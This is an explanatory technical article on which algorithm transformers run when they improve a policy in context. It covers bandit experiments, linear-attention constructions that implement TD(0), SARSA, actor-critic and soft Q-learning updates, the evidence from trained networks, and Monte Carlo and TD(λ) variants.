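# Which algorithm improves a transformer's policy in context: temporal-difference, Monte Carlo, model-based and Bayesian accounts

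## Background: how a network with frozen weights learns from rewards

A neural network does in-context reinforcement learning when it improves at a reward task by using the experience in its input, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial, error and reward, changes the weights instead. During in-context learning, only the context grows from round to round, as new states, actions and rewards are added to the record that the network receives as input.

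Suppose a language model plays two slot machines for 30 rounds. Machine A pays out on 30% of plays and machine B on 65%, but the prompt gives neither figure. After each round, the experimenter adds a line with the machine chosen and the result, then sends the whole prompt back for the next choice. The model's early choices look haphazard, but by the last rounds it mostly plays B. The final record might show 10 plays of A with 3 wins and 20 plays of B with 13. The model's weights don't change between rounds, and each choice starts again from the text of the record, so its preference for B must come from what it computes while reading. It might average the results for each machine, infer what sort of game this is, or do something that matches no textbook method.

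Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, tested a version of this case on Claude v1.3, an early language model from Anthropic. The model visited four casinos 24 times each, and every casino had two machines that paid 50 cents or nothing. Averaged over 50 simulated runs, regret (the reward missed by not playing the better machine) fell from 0.09 on the first trial to 0.05 on the last.

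Some models hardly improve. Lim, Damerla and colleagues (*TextBandit*, 2025) gave four small open models 25 rounds per game with machines that paid 30% and 65% of the time. They report that Qwen3-4B chose the better machine on 89.2% of rounds and that the other three stayed under 40%. These figures may be unreliable, because each model's reported total reward, divided by the 12,500 rounds played, equals its best-machine rate. For Qwen3-4B, that would mean a payout on 89% of rounds, though no machine paid more than 65% of the time.

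Newer models can also write out their reasoning before they choose, which puts part of the computation in readable text. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this made GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models explore more like people, who mix random and deliberate exploration, in a two-machine task with 10 rounds per game. The dispute over algorithms mostly concerns the rest of the computation, which happens inside a forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output.

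### States, returns and values

The standard model of a reward task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. One step (state, action, reward, next state) is called a transition. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

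The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counted for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return from there,

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1} R_{t+i} \,\middle|\, S_t = s\right],$$

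where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $R_{t+i}$ the reward $i$ steps later. Policy evaluation means estimating $v_\pi$ for a fixed policy. Policy improvement means changing the policy to earn more, for instance by shifting towards actions that lead to states of higher value. As Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, alternating the two can produce the best possible policy.

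The slot machines are a bandit, a reinforcement-learning problem with only one state. Actions don't change the state, so the value of a machine is its average payout, 0.30 or 0.65, and the discount factor is not needed. This makes bandits easy to study, but it also removes most of the differences between reinforcement-learning algorithms.

### What a transformer does with the record

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits its input into tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word in text, but it may hold a whole transition in networks built for decision tasks. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a correction for every position and adds it to the vector there. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the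 probabilities of the next word or action.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions, and it works as a weighted lookup. From each vector the network computes a query, a key and a value (a different sense of the word from the value of a state). It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. In matrix form, with $D$ the length of the vectors,

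$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{D}\right)V,$$

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Suppose the query at round 31 matches every past play of machine B equally and nothing else, and the values hold the rewards. Each of the 20 plays gets a weight of 1/20, and the lookup returns 13/20, or 0.65. So one attention step is enough, in principle, to average past rewards.

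Linear attention replaces the softmax with the identity, so the raw match scores serve as weights. The same lookup would then return 13, the number of wins, unless another step divided it by the number of plays. Theorists accept this difference from real models because it turns the layers into products of matrices, which they can prove theorems about.

Researchers often use probes and ablations to study what happens inside a network. A probe is a simple decoder trained to read some quantity, such as the estimated payout of B, from the network's activations, the numbers it produces while it runs. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Ablation helps test whether the network does, by removing or blocking an internal component to see how the output changes.

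### The outer and the inner algorithm

An outer learning algorithm trains the weights over many tasks, and an inner one is whatever the trained network runs on its context once the weights are frozen. The literature often uses one name for both.

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) gave the clearest early demonstration that a network with frozen weights can learn from rewards. It used a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input step by step and carries a memory forward. The outer algorithm, actor-critic, adjusts the weights using estimates of value. It trained the network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 trials each, with new payout probabilities for every bandit. With its weights then frozen, the network beat two standard bandit algorithms on fresh problems: UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average payout, and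 Thompson sampling, the bandit form of posterior sampling. It did worse than the Gittins index, the optimal method for that setting. Without the reward in its input, the network performed at chance.

In a second set of bandits, the two payout probabilities always summed to one, so a loss on one machine was evidence that the other was more likely to pay out. The usual forms of UCB and Thompson sampling don't use that link, but the network had learned it during training. The inner algorithm, which the network runs in context, therefore need not resemble the outer algorithm that trained it, so knowing how a network was trained is not enough to tell which algorithm it runs.

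### Four kinds of pretraining

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate a learner. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each run whole, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones (an episode is one attempt, after which the environment resets). The transformer then learned to predict every action in these histories from what came before, by minimising

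$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \,\middle|\, h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where $n$ runs over the histories, $h_{t-1}$ is the history so far and $o_t$ the current observation. The source policy improves along each history. To predict the next action well, the network has to output a policy a little better than the one in its context.

One of the test tasks was Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid in which the agent knows its own coordinates and must find an invisible goal within 20 steps. After training on 2,000 learning histories, the transformer improved on new tasks from its own attempts, with no change to its weights. A control transformer trained only on expert play, without the learning phase, failed to explore and learn in most settings. Near-optimal learning also required a context of two to four episodes, long enough to include an improvement in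 the policy.

The transformer also needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. This is partly because the source algorithm ran 100 copies in parallel, so each copy's saved history shows fast progress for the experience it contains. But the researchers got a similar gain from a source with a single copy by keeping only every tenth episode of its history, so that the training data showed larger improvements from one episode to the next. A network that learns faster than the source algorithm is not reproducing its updates one for one, but the training data still don't determine what steps the network computes internally.

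The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023), learns from correct answers instead. Each training example contains a record of interactions with a task, possibly from random play, and a current state. The label is the best action in that state, which the researchers can compute because they built the task. On five-armed bandits, the trained network explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms, although no training label demonstrated exploration. Lee and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the trained network's behaviour is equivalent to posterior sampling.

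A third regime trains the network by reinforcement learning on many tasks, using only the reward it obtains as the training signal, as in the bandit experiments of 2016. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL$^2$*, used the total reward over several episodes of the same task, so the network benefits from exploring in early episodes when this raises its reward in later ones. The objective does not specify how the network should obtain a high reward. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to value estimation and obtained linear-attention networks that implement temporal-difference updates.

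Large language models are first trained under a fourth regime, predicting the next token in ordinary text, and developers usually fine-tune them afterwards. Next-token prediction was not designed to teach models to solve bandit problems. The evidence on how these models learn from reward is also more recent. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) notes that most work on in-context reinforcement learning has used small models trained from scratch for games or robotics.

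Of the four, only Algorithm Distillation builds a learning rule into the training targets. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained to predict the right action, not the actions of an agent that is still learning. Reinforcement pretraining has no target actions, which is why Moeini and colleagues regard a learning algorithm found there as truly emergent. Text is harder to classify because it contains reinforcement learning textbooks and examples of people learning from mistakes, but no one placed a particular learning rule in the targets.

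### Five answers to the question

On the temporal-difference account, the network corrects its value estimates using the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state minus the estimate for the current one. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. On the Monte Carlo account, it averages the complete returns that followed each state or action. On the model-based account, it estimates which states and rewards follow each action and computes values or a plan from those estimates. On the Bayesian account, it computes the probability of each possible task given the record and acts on those probabilities. One way to do this is posterior sampling, which draws one task at random according to the probabilities and acts optimally for it. The fifth view is that the network runs a mixture of procedures, shaped by its training data, that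 matches no textbook algorithm.

### Three levels of claim

A statement such as "this network does temporal-difference learning" can mean three things, each stronger than the last. It can mean that the network makes the same choices as the algorithm, that it also represents the same internal quantities, or that it also computes them by the same steps.

Schubert and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic equation for learning in people, to Claude's choices. After a reward $r$, the estimate $V$ for the chosen machine becomes $V + \alpha(r - V)$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The best fit used two rates, 0.87 after results better than expected and 0.10 after worse ones. From an estimate of 25 cents, one win raises $V$ to about 47 cents, and one loss lowers it only to 22.5. The model describes the choices well, but this does not show that any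 number inside Claude equals $V$.

To claim that a network computes the same internal quantities as an algorithm, researchers have to examine its activations. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, asked language models to find the one biased button among four, fitted a model of belief to their choices, and then examined the residual stream of gpt-oss-20b, a language model with public weights. The activations changed from round to round as the fitted model predicted. The task pays no reward during sampling, so it is related to in-context reinforcement learning but not an example of it. The same method can still be used to study in-context reinforcement learning.

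It is even harder to show that a network follows the same steps as a particular algorithm. Two networks may both arrive at 0.65 for machine B, but one might take a single weighted average over 20 plays while the other starts from a guess and corrects it layer by layer. A probe on the last layer would find 0.65 in both networks.

Agreement in behaviour is weak evidence for the stronger claims. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations of chosen units with those from a different input, to find the smallest group of units that carried the answer. The group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

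Disagreement in behaviour is stronger evidence than agreement, because a network that ran an algorithm's exact steps would also make the same choices. Comparing total reward alone can miss this disagreement. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found that Decision-Pretrained Transformers can collect almost as much reward as Thompson sampling while their action probabilities violate rules that every posterior sampler must satisfy.

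## The temporal-difference account

The temporal-difference account has the most detailed evidence at the level of steps, the strictest of the three levels of claim. Researchers have written down weights that make a small transformer perform temporal-difference updates, one per layer. They have also found nearly the same weights in networks trained only to produce good value estimates. Most of this work concerns policy evaluation, in which the network never chooses an action.

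### The TD(0) update and why it is not gradient descent

A value estimate needs some way to describe states. The usual choice in this literature gives each state $s$ a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s)$, and estimates its value as the weighted sum $w^\top\phi(s)$. The $d$ numbers in $w$ are value weights, and they have nothing to do with the weights of the transformer. After a transition from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the simplest temporal-difference method, TD(0), makes the change

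$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\phi(s), \qquad \delta = r + \gamma\, w^\top\phi(s') - w^\top\phi(s),$$

where $\delta$ is the TD error and $\alpha$ the learning rate.

Suppose there are two states, X and Y, each with its own feature, so that $w$ is a table with one estimate per state. The discount factor is 0.5, the current estimate is 0 for X and 1 for Y, and the agent moves from X to Y without a reward. The TD error is $0 + 0.5 \times 1 - 0 = 0.5$. TD(0) raises the estimate for X by $0.5\alpha$ and does not change the estimate for Y.

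Gradient descent on the squared error would change both estimates, because the estimate for Y is part of the error too. The result is the residual-gradient update,

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta\,\big(\phi(s) - \gamma\,\phi(s')\big),$$

which raises X by $0.5\alpha$ and also lowers Y by $0.25\alpha$. That is a strange thing to do to Y, since nothing has happened there to suggest that its estimate was too high. TD(0) avoids it by treating the bootstrapped target as a constant and differentiating only the estimate for the state that the agent left. The textbook name for this is a semi-gradient method.

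TD(0) is not gradient descent on any smooth loss. If it were, a small change in Y's estimate would affect X's correction exactly as much as the same change in X's estimate would affect Y's correction. Here X's correction depends on Y's estimate, but Y gets no correction at all. The earlier proofs that transformers can perform regression in context by gradient descent therefore do not cover reinforcement learning, and temporal-difference updates need their own construction.

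### A transformer built to perform the updates

That construction comes from Wang and colleagues, here the group behind the linear-attention networks for value estimation, not the one that trained recurrent networks on bandits in 2016. Their network receives $n$ transitions from an agent that follows a fixed policy, plus one query state, and must output the value of the query state. Because the policy is fixed, actions drop out of the record. The input is a matrix,

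$$Z_0 = \begin{bmatrix} \phi_0 & \cdots & \phi_{n-1} & \phi_q \\ \gamma\phi_1 & \cdots & \gamma\phi_n & 0 \\ R_1 & \cdots & R_n & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $\phi_i$ is short for $\phi(S_i)$. Each column but the last is one transition. It has the features of the state at the top, the discounted features of the next state in the middle, and the reward at the bottom. The last column contains the features of the query state and zeros.

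A layer of linear attention adds a correction to this matrix:

$$Z_{l+1} = Z_l + \tfrac{1}{n}\, P Z_l M \left(Z_l^\top Q Z_l\right).$$

The product $Z_l^\top Q Z_l$ gives a match score for every pair of columns, $PZ_l$ is what each column contributes, and the mask $M$ stops the query column from contributing anything. Wang and colleagues choose

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} -C^\top & C^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

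written in blocks that match the three parts of a column. $C$ can be any $d \times d$ matrix, and setting it to $\alpha$ times the identity gives an ordinary learning rate.

With this $P$, a layer reads and writes only the bottom row, so the features never change. Call the bottom entry of column $i$ at some layer $y_i$. The matrix $Q$ makes the match score between a contributing column $i$ and a receiving column $j$ equal to $(C\phi_i)^\top(\gamma\phi'_j - \phi_j)$, where $\phi_j$ and $\phi'_j$ are the features of the state and next state in column $j$. Adding up the contributions, the layer changes the bottom entry of column $j$ by

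$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(C\phi_i)^\top(\gamma\phi'_j - \phi_j) = \Delta w^\top(\gamma\phi'_j - \phi_j), \qquad \Delta w = \frac{1}{n}\, C\sum_i y_i\,\phi_i.$$

Suppose every $y_i$ is the TD error of its transition under the current value weights $w$. Then $\Delta w$ is one batch TD update, meaning TD(0) averaged over all the transitions. Before the layer, column $j$ contained $R_j + \gamma w^\top\phi'_j - w^\top\phi_j$, where $R_j$ is the transition's reward. Adding $\Delta w^\top(\gamma\phi'_j - \phi_j)$ gives the same expression with $w + \Delta w$ in place of $w$, which is the TD error after the update. So if the bottom row contains TD errors at the start of a layer, it contains the updated ones at the end.

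The row does start that way, because with $w = 0$ every value estimate is zero and the TD error of a transition is its reward. The query column has zeros where the next state would be, so each layer adds $-\Delta w^\top\phi_q$ to its bottom entry, which is therefore always minus the value estimate for the query state. The network flips the sign and outputs that estimate. After $l$ layers, the output equals the estimate that $l$ batch TD updates starting from $w = 0$ would produce, which is the theorem's claim. Each layer can also have its own $C$.

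The value weights themselves never appear in any column. They exist only through their effects on the errors and on the query.

For example, an agent goes from X to Y with no reward, then from Y back to X with a reward of 1, and the task is to estimate the value of X. The discount factor stays at 0.5, and $C$ is twice the identity, which cancels the factor $1/n$.

| After layer | Bottom entry, X to Y | Bottom entry, Y to X | Bottom entry, query X | Implied estimates for X and Y |
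|---|---|---|---|---|
| input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 and 1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | −0.625 | 0.625 and 1.25 |

In layer 1, only the step out of Y has an error, so only the estimate for Y rises. The higher estimate for Y gives the step from X to Y an error of 0.5, although its reward is zero, and layer 2 uses that error to raise the estimate for X. With more layers, the estimates approach the true values, 2/3 for X and 4/3 for Y. With one feature per state, the effect of a reward moves back one transition per layer, so a shallow network of this kind cannot connect a state to a reward many steps away.

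Wang and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically by running the network and the algorithm side by side on random prompts. After 40 layers, the two agreed to about one part in ten billion. Averaged over 300 random tasks with 5 to 10 states each, a 15-layer network with these hand-set weights became more accurate as its context grew.

The same architecture can also implement other algorithms. Adding a second pair of blocks to $Q$ gives residual-gradient updates, and adding a second attention head with extra memory gives a version of TD for average reward. Changing the mask gives TD($\lambda$), a family that runs from TD(0) to Monte Carlo. A proof that a transformer can run TD is therefore weak evidence that any particular transformer does.

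### Where the errors should be

The construction implies that, after layer $l$, the position of each past transition should contain that transition's TD error, computed with the value estimates after $l$ updates. The query position should contain a value estimate and no TD error. Since the errors change as the estimates improve, a probe should decode something close to the raw reward in early layers and the corrected error in later ones. With enough layers, and features able to express the true values, the errors should shrink towards zero, so a researcher who probed only the last layer might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the transformer does not compute TD errors.

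The temporal-difference account also makes a causal prediction. If someone changed the error at one past transition, the value estimate at the query position should change proportionally in the next layer. The size of the effect should depend on how much the features of the transition's starting state overlap with those of the query state. Changing the error at a transition from an unrelated state should have no effect in that layer, though it could have one in later layers.

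In the construction, all past transitions have TD errors at the same time, and each layer revises them in parallel. The more familiar picture of a TD error is a brief signal when a reward arrives. Early transitions in the construction also receive corrections from later ones. The causal mask in a standard language model prevents this, so such a model could run at most a modified version.

### What training found

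To test whether training would produce these weights, Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer on random policy-evaluation tasks. The layers shared one $P$ and one $Q$, each 9 by 9, and all 162 entries were trainable. The training algorithm was also a temporal-difference method, applied to the network's outputs, and it did not specify how the network should compute them.

The tasks were variants of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which the agent moves forward along a line of states by one or two steps at a time. Each task had 10 states, with new random transition probabilities and rewards. Each state also had four random features, which generally can't express 10 separate values exactly, so even the best possible estimates contained some error. The context was 30 transitions long, and the discount factor was 0.9. Training went through 4,000 tasks with 320 updates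 on each, and the researchers repeated it with 30 random seeds.

The learned matrices closely matched the construction, up to a scaling factor. In $P$ the bottom-right entry grew while the rest stayed near zero. In $Q$ the top-left block approached minus the identity and the block beside it approached the identity. The researchers rescaled both matrices before comparing them, because doubling $P$ while halving $Q$ doesn't change what the network computes. The trained network's outputs also closely tracked those of batch TD. Networks with two and four layers gave the same pattern, while one-layer networks learned a slightly different matrix that is equivalent for a single update.

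The architecture could also express a residual-gradient solution, which has the same blocks as the TD solution in the top rows of $Q$ and another pair, with the signs reversed, in the rows below. Those lower entries stayed near zero, so training produced TD even though the architecture could express both solutions equally well. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the account, but the outer algorithm was also TD, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different training signal would have led to the same inner algorithm.

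The researchers also tested CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, with randomised physics, rewards and features and a longer context of 250 transitions. The same structure emerged, with some noise, after 10,000 tasks. When each layer had its own weights, the first layer resembled the construction, but the block of $Q$ that acts on the next state's features faded in deeper layers. These networks' outputs stayed close to those of batch TD, so the evidence that they behave like TD is stronger than the evidence that they carry out its steps.

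When Wang and colleagues kept either the dynamics or the features the same in every task, they did not observe in-context TD. A likely reason is that a network can store whatever never changes in its weights, which reduces the need to infer it from the context. Whether TD emerges thus depends on the training tasks as well as the architecture. This limits what the experiment shows about other networks, since few real training distributions randomise everything so thoroughly.

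The network's architecture also mattered. A linear recurrent network can only add up its input tokens with fixed weights, so Wang and colleagues argue that it can't form a TD error, which requires products between tokens. They also trained a small non-linear recurrent network on the same tasks, and its estimates got worse as the context grew. But that network's memory held just four numbers per layer, which is very little for this task, and the recurrent bandit learners of 2016 show that non-linear recurrent networks can do some kind of in-context reinforcement learning.

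Less has been proved about training than experiments have shown. Wang and colleagues prove for one layer that the average training update never moves weights out of a certain family that includes TD solutions, but they don't prove that training reaches this family. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a proof about the minimisers of the pretraining loss. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) and *One for All* (2026) extend the construction to softmax and other non-linear attention.

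### From estimating values to choosing better actions

SARSA is the simplest temporal-difference method for policy improvement. It applies the TD(0) update to action values and bootstraps from the value of the action the agent takes next. Its name comes from the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in the update. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally one at random, so better estimates lead to a better policy.

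Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, construct a single linear-attention block that performs one batch SARSA update exactly. The transition columns look much like those in the policy-evaluation construction, but the last column now contains the current value weights $w$, preceded by a 1. The block makes the match score between that column and transition $i$ equal to

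$$r_{i+1} + \gamma\, w^\top\phi(s_{i+1},a_{i+1}) - w^\top\phi(s_i,a_i),$$

which is the TD error. Each transition contributes its own features times the learning rate, and the weighted sum, added to $w$, is the SARSA update.

The policy-evaluation network stores the TD error in the residual stream at each past transition, while in this network the error is an attention score that no position stores. A probe designed for one network would therefore miss the TD error in the other, even if both ran temporal-difference learning exactly.

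Liang and Lai's network reads 20 steps of experience together with $w$ and applies an update rule to output a new $w$, instead of reading a growing record and choosing actions. A program outside the network handles memory and the choice of actions. It turns the new $w$ into a policy, collects 20 more steps and builds the next prompt.

The same block with a longer prompt can perform an actor-critic update. Here the critic estimates state values with weights $w$, and the actor is a separate set of policy weights $\lambda$. One TD error corrects both. If a transition turns out better than the critic expected, the critic raises its estimate for the state and the actor makes the chosen action more likely:

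$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\,\delta_i\, g_\lambda(s_i,a_i).$$

The vector $g_\lambda(s_i,a_i)$ is the direction in which to change $\lambda$ so that action $a_i$ becomes more likely in state $s_i$.

Liang and Lai train the block by computing the desired update with the textbook formula and penalising any difference from it, so the block learns to imitate the algorithm itself. They prove that, if the training tasks are varied enough and the weights start close enough to a correct solution, an idealised form of gradient descent converges exponentially fast to such a solution. In their experiments the weights started from small random values and still converged, so the result seems to hold more widely than the theorem covers. After training on 5,000 random tasks with 9 states and 4 actions, the cosine similarity between the learned blocks and the construction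 was 1.000. Liang and Lai had set the other blocks of the matrices to zero or proved that they don't affect the output, so only the match in the active blocks matters.

The trained SARSA network earned an average return of 0.41 on 100 new tasks, compared with 0.42 for the formula. Liang and Lai then tested the same frozen network on a three-by-three grid with a cliff in the middle, although it had never trained on a grid. Its policy reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as the formula's. The best possible policy takes 4.50 steps, and random moves take about 53. The network evidently learned the update rule rather than a set of solutions.

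However, the actor-critic prompt already contains $g_\lambda$, so the network doesn't have to compute that part of the update. When Liang and Lai replaced $g_\lambda$ with the raw features of the chosen action, the average return levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.39 for the formula, and more training didn't close the gap. The critic's half of the update was still exact. Computing $g_\lambda$ requires the features of every action the agent could have taken, but the raw prompt contains only those of the chosen action.

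Q-learning bootstraps from the best next action rather than the one the agent took, so it can learn a good policy from the records of a bad one. Linear attention has no counterpart to the maximum over actions that this requires. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) solves this with two layers. A softmax layer averages the features of the possible next actions, giving most weight to those with high estimated values, and a linear layer then performs the TD update.

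A temperature $\tau$ controls how close the average is to the maximum. If two next actions have estimated values of 1 and 0.5, the average is about 0.96 at a temperature of 0.2 and about 0.997 at 0.1. Mo and colleagues prove that their network implements this soft version of Q-learning exactly, and that the gap to standard Q-learning vanishes as the temperature falls to zero. The prompt lists every candidate next action, and a fixed mask restricts each transition to its own candidates.

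Training again imitated the update. The loss compared the network's final output with one step of soft Q-learning and set no target for the action-selection layer inside, but that layer still took on the predicted form. After training on 46.4 million random tasks, the network's preferred actions agreed with those of Q-learning almost every time. The proof about training is local here too, and covers a reduced set of weights. It also shows that a lower temperature, which makes action selection more precise, can require many more training steps. In the worst case the number of steps grows as $\tau^{-5}$ at a given learning rate, so halving the temperature multiplies it by 32. In the experiments, networks trained at low temperatures selected actions less sharply than intended.

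Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, use the same mathematics for the outer algorithm. They train a GPT-style transformer to output the value of each action given the history so far. The training target is the reward plus the network's highest value at the next step. At test time the network picks the action with the highest value. It is never trained to copy an inner update.

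In Dark Room, the invisible-goal task from the work on Algorithm Distillation, this network earned an average reward of 14.5 after training on random behaviour. A version trained on complete Monte Carlo returns earned 9.3, and one without the context earned 0.4. The gap between the first two is only suggestive, because their confidence intervals overlap and reflect variation between episodes, not between training runs. The proofs bound how far the policy can fall short of the best one when the training data cover the important actions. A separate construction shows that a transformer has enough capacity for the task, but Lin and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that training will find that solution or that each attention layer performs a value update. Bootstrapping helped the outer algorithm, which trains the network, but these results don't establish which algorithm the network runs in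 context.

### How far the evidence reaches

The strongest evidence for the account is the policy-evaluation experiment, in which the network was trained only on the quality of its estimates, yet its learned weights matched those of a known algorithm entry by entry. This is much stronger evidence than similar choices or a successful probe. The account also explains why transformers can benefit from depth, since each layer can improve on the previous layer's estimates. The SARSA and actor-critic constructions show that the error used to evaluate a policy can also be used to improve it, so going from values to actions needs no new kind of computation.

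The researchers have not yet trained a network to act from reward alone and found, on inspection, that it runs temporal-difference updates. In the experiment where TD emerged on its own, the network estimated values for a fixed policy and never acted. In the SARSA, actor-critic and soft Q-learning experiments, the researchers computed the desired update and trained the network to reproduce it. This shows that a transformer can learn the rule, but not that it would do so without being given the update as a target.

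The closest thing to a test of the temporal-difference (TD) account did not favour it. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer to do in-context reinforcement learning on planning tasks modelled on rodent behaviour, then examined what it had learned. Its strategy fit neither standard model-free learning, which includes TD methods, nor standard model-based planning. The network stored intermediate results at the positions of past experiences and looked them up when it had to decide.

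## The Monte Carlo and model-based accounts

A transformer can use attention to look up past experience, as Fang's network did. A Monte Carlo method could look up how earlier attempts turned out, and a model-based method could look up what each action led to. Both methods are natural for a transformer, but there is less evidence for them than for temporal-difference updates.

### Updating towards the observed return

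A Monte Carlo method waits until it has seen the whole return that followed a visit to a state, then moves its estimate towards it:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(G_t - w^\top\phi(S_t)\big)\,\phi(S_t), \qquad G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The Monte Carlo update uses the return $G_t$ where TD(0) uses the reward plus a discounted estimate of the next state's value. If each state has its own feature and the learning rate is one over the number of visits to that state so far, the Monte Carlo estimate of the state's value is the average of its returns.

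Because $G_t$ contains no estimates, the update is ordinary gradient descent on a squared error. So although the proofs that transformers can do regression in context by gradient descent don't cover TD, they do cover Monte Carlo policy evaluation if the prompt pairs each state with its return.

The disadvantage is that long returns are noisy. If every reward has independent noise of variance 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, a long return has variance $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \cdots$, or about 5.3, while a one-step target built on the true value of the next state has variance 1. In practice the true value is unknown, and a bootstrapped target, which uses an estimate instead, can be badly wrong early in learning.

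### Averaging returns with one attention layer

Suppose each past position holds the features of a state and the return that followed it. Softmax attention can then estimate the value of the current state $s$ in one step:

$$\hat v(s) = \sum_i \frac{e^{\beta\,\phi(s)^\top\phi(s_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\,\phi(s)^\top\phi(s_j)}}\;G_i.$$

The parameter $\beta$, which training can set, controls how strongly attention favours close matches. Suppose the record has 20 visits, four of them to state X with returns of 1, 0, 1 and 1. With one feature per state and $\beta = 5$, each visit to X gets about 148 times the weight of any other visit, so the four get 97% of the total weight. If every other return was 0, the estimate is 0.73, while the average of the four returns is 0.75. To compare actions, the keys would include the action taken, and the network would do one lookup per candidate action.

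Real records contain rewards, not returns. When the agent visits a state, the later rewards haven't arrived yet, and the causal mask in a standard language model stops that position from ever seeing them. The network can get around this by adding up the same terms in a different order. Within one episode, with $r_k$ as the reward for step $k$,

$$\sum_{i:\,s_i=s} G_i \;=\; \sum_k r_k \sum_{i\le k,\;s_i=s}\gamma^{\,k-i}.$$

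The inner sum uses only visits that came before the reward. One attention layer could store at each reward a record of the states visited so far, with older visits weighted less. The query in the next layer could then weight each reward by the total weight of $s$ in that record. Dividing the weighted sum of rewards by the number of visits to $s$ gives the average return. So two attention layers and a division are enough in principle, although nobody seems to have found this circuit in a trained network.

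Episodic control is the extreme case in which the agent doesn't average at all. It finds the remembered episode that best matches the present situation and repeats what worked. In attention, this corresponds to a large $\beta$ and keys that also encode position, so that nearly all the weight falls on one past visit. A common version keeps the best return seen for each action. This version learns quickly in a deterministic world, where a single success shows that the same moves will work again. It does badly on slot machines, because after one win it rates a machine that pays 30% of the time as if it always paid. In a deterministic grid such as Dark Room, visits that lead down the same path give the same return, so retrieving one return gives the same estimate as averaging many.

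### The TD(λ) mask

The fading record of past states is a standard device in reinforcement learning, where it is known as an eligibility trace. TD($\lambda$) uses it to move between TD(0) and Monte Carlo:

$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + \phi(S_t), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t.$$

Each TD error corrects the state the agent has just left and, by a smaller amount, the states before it. With $\lambda = 0$, each error corrects only the state just left, and the update is TD(0). With $\lambda = 1$, the total correction for a state is the discounted sum of the TD errors from that state onward. Each error adds a discounted estimate for the next state and the following error subtracts it, so if $w$ stays fixed during the pass, the sum reduces to the Monte Carlo correction, $G_t - w^\top\phi(S_t)$.

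Wang and colleagues, whose linear-attention network performs one TD update per layer, get a version of TD($\lambda$) by changing only the mask $M$. For three transitions and a query, the new mask is

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda^2 & \lambda & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The network now pairs the error at each transition with that transition's features plus $\lambda$ times the previous transition's features, $\lambda^2$ times the features of the one before that, and so on.

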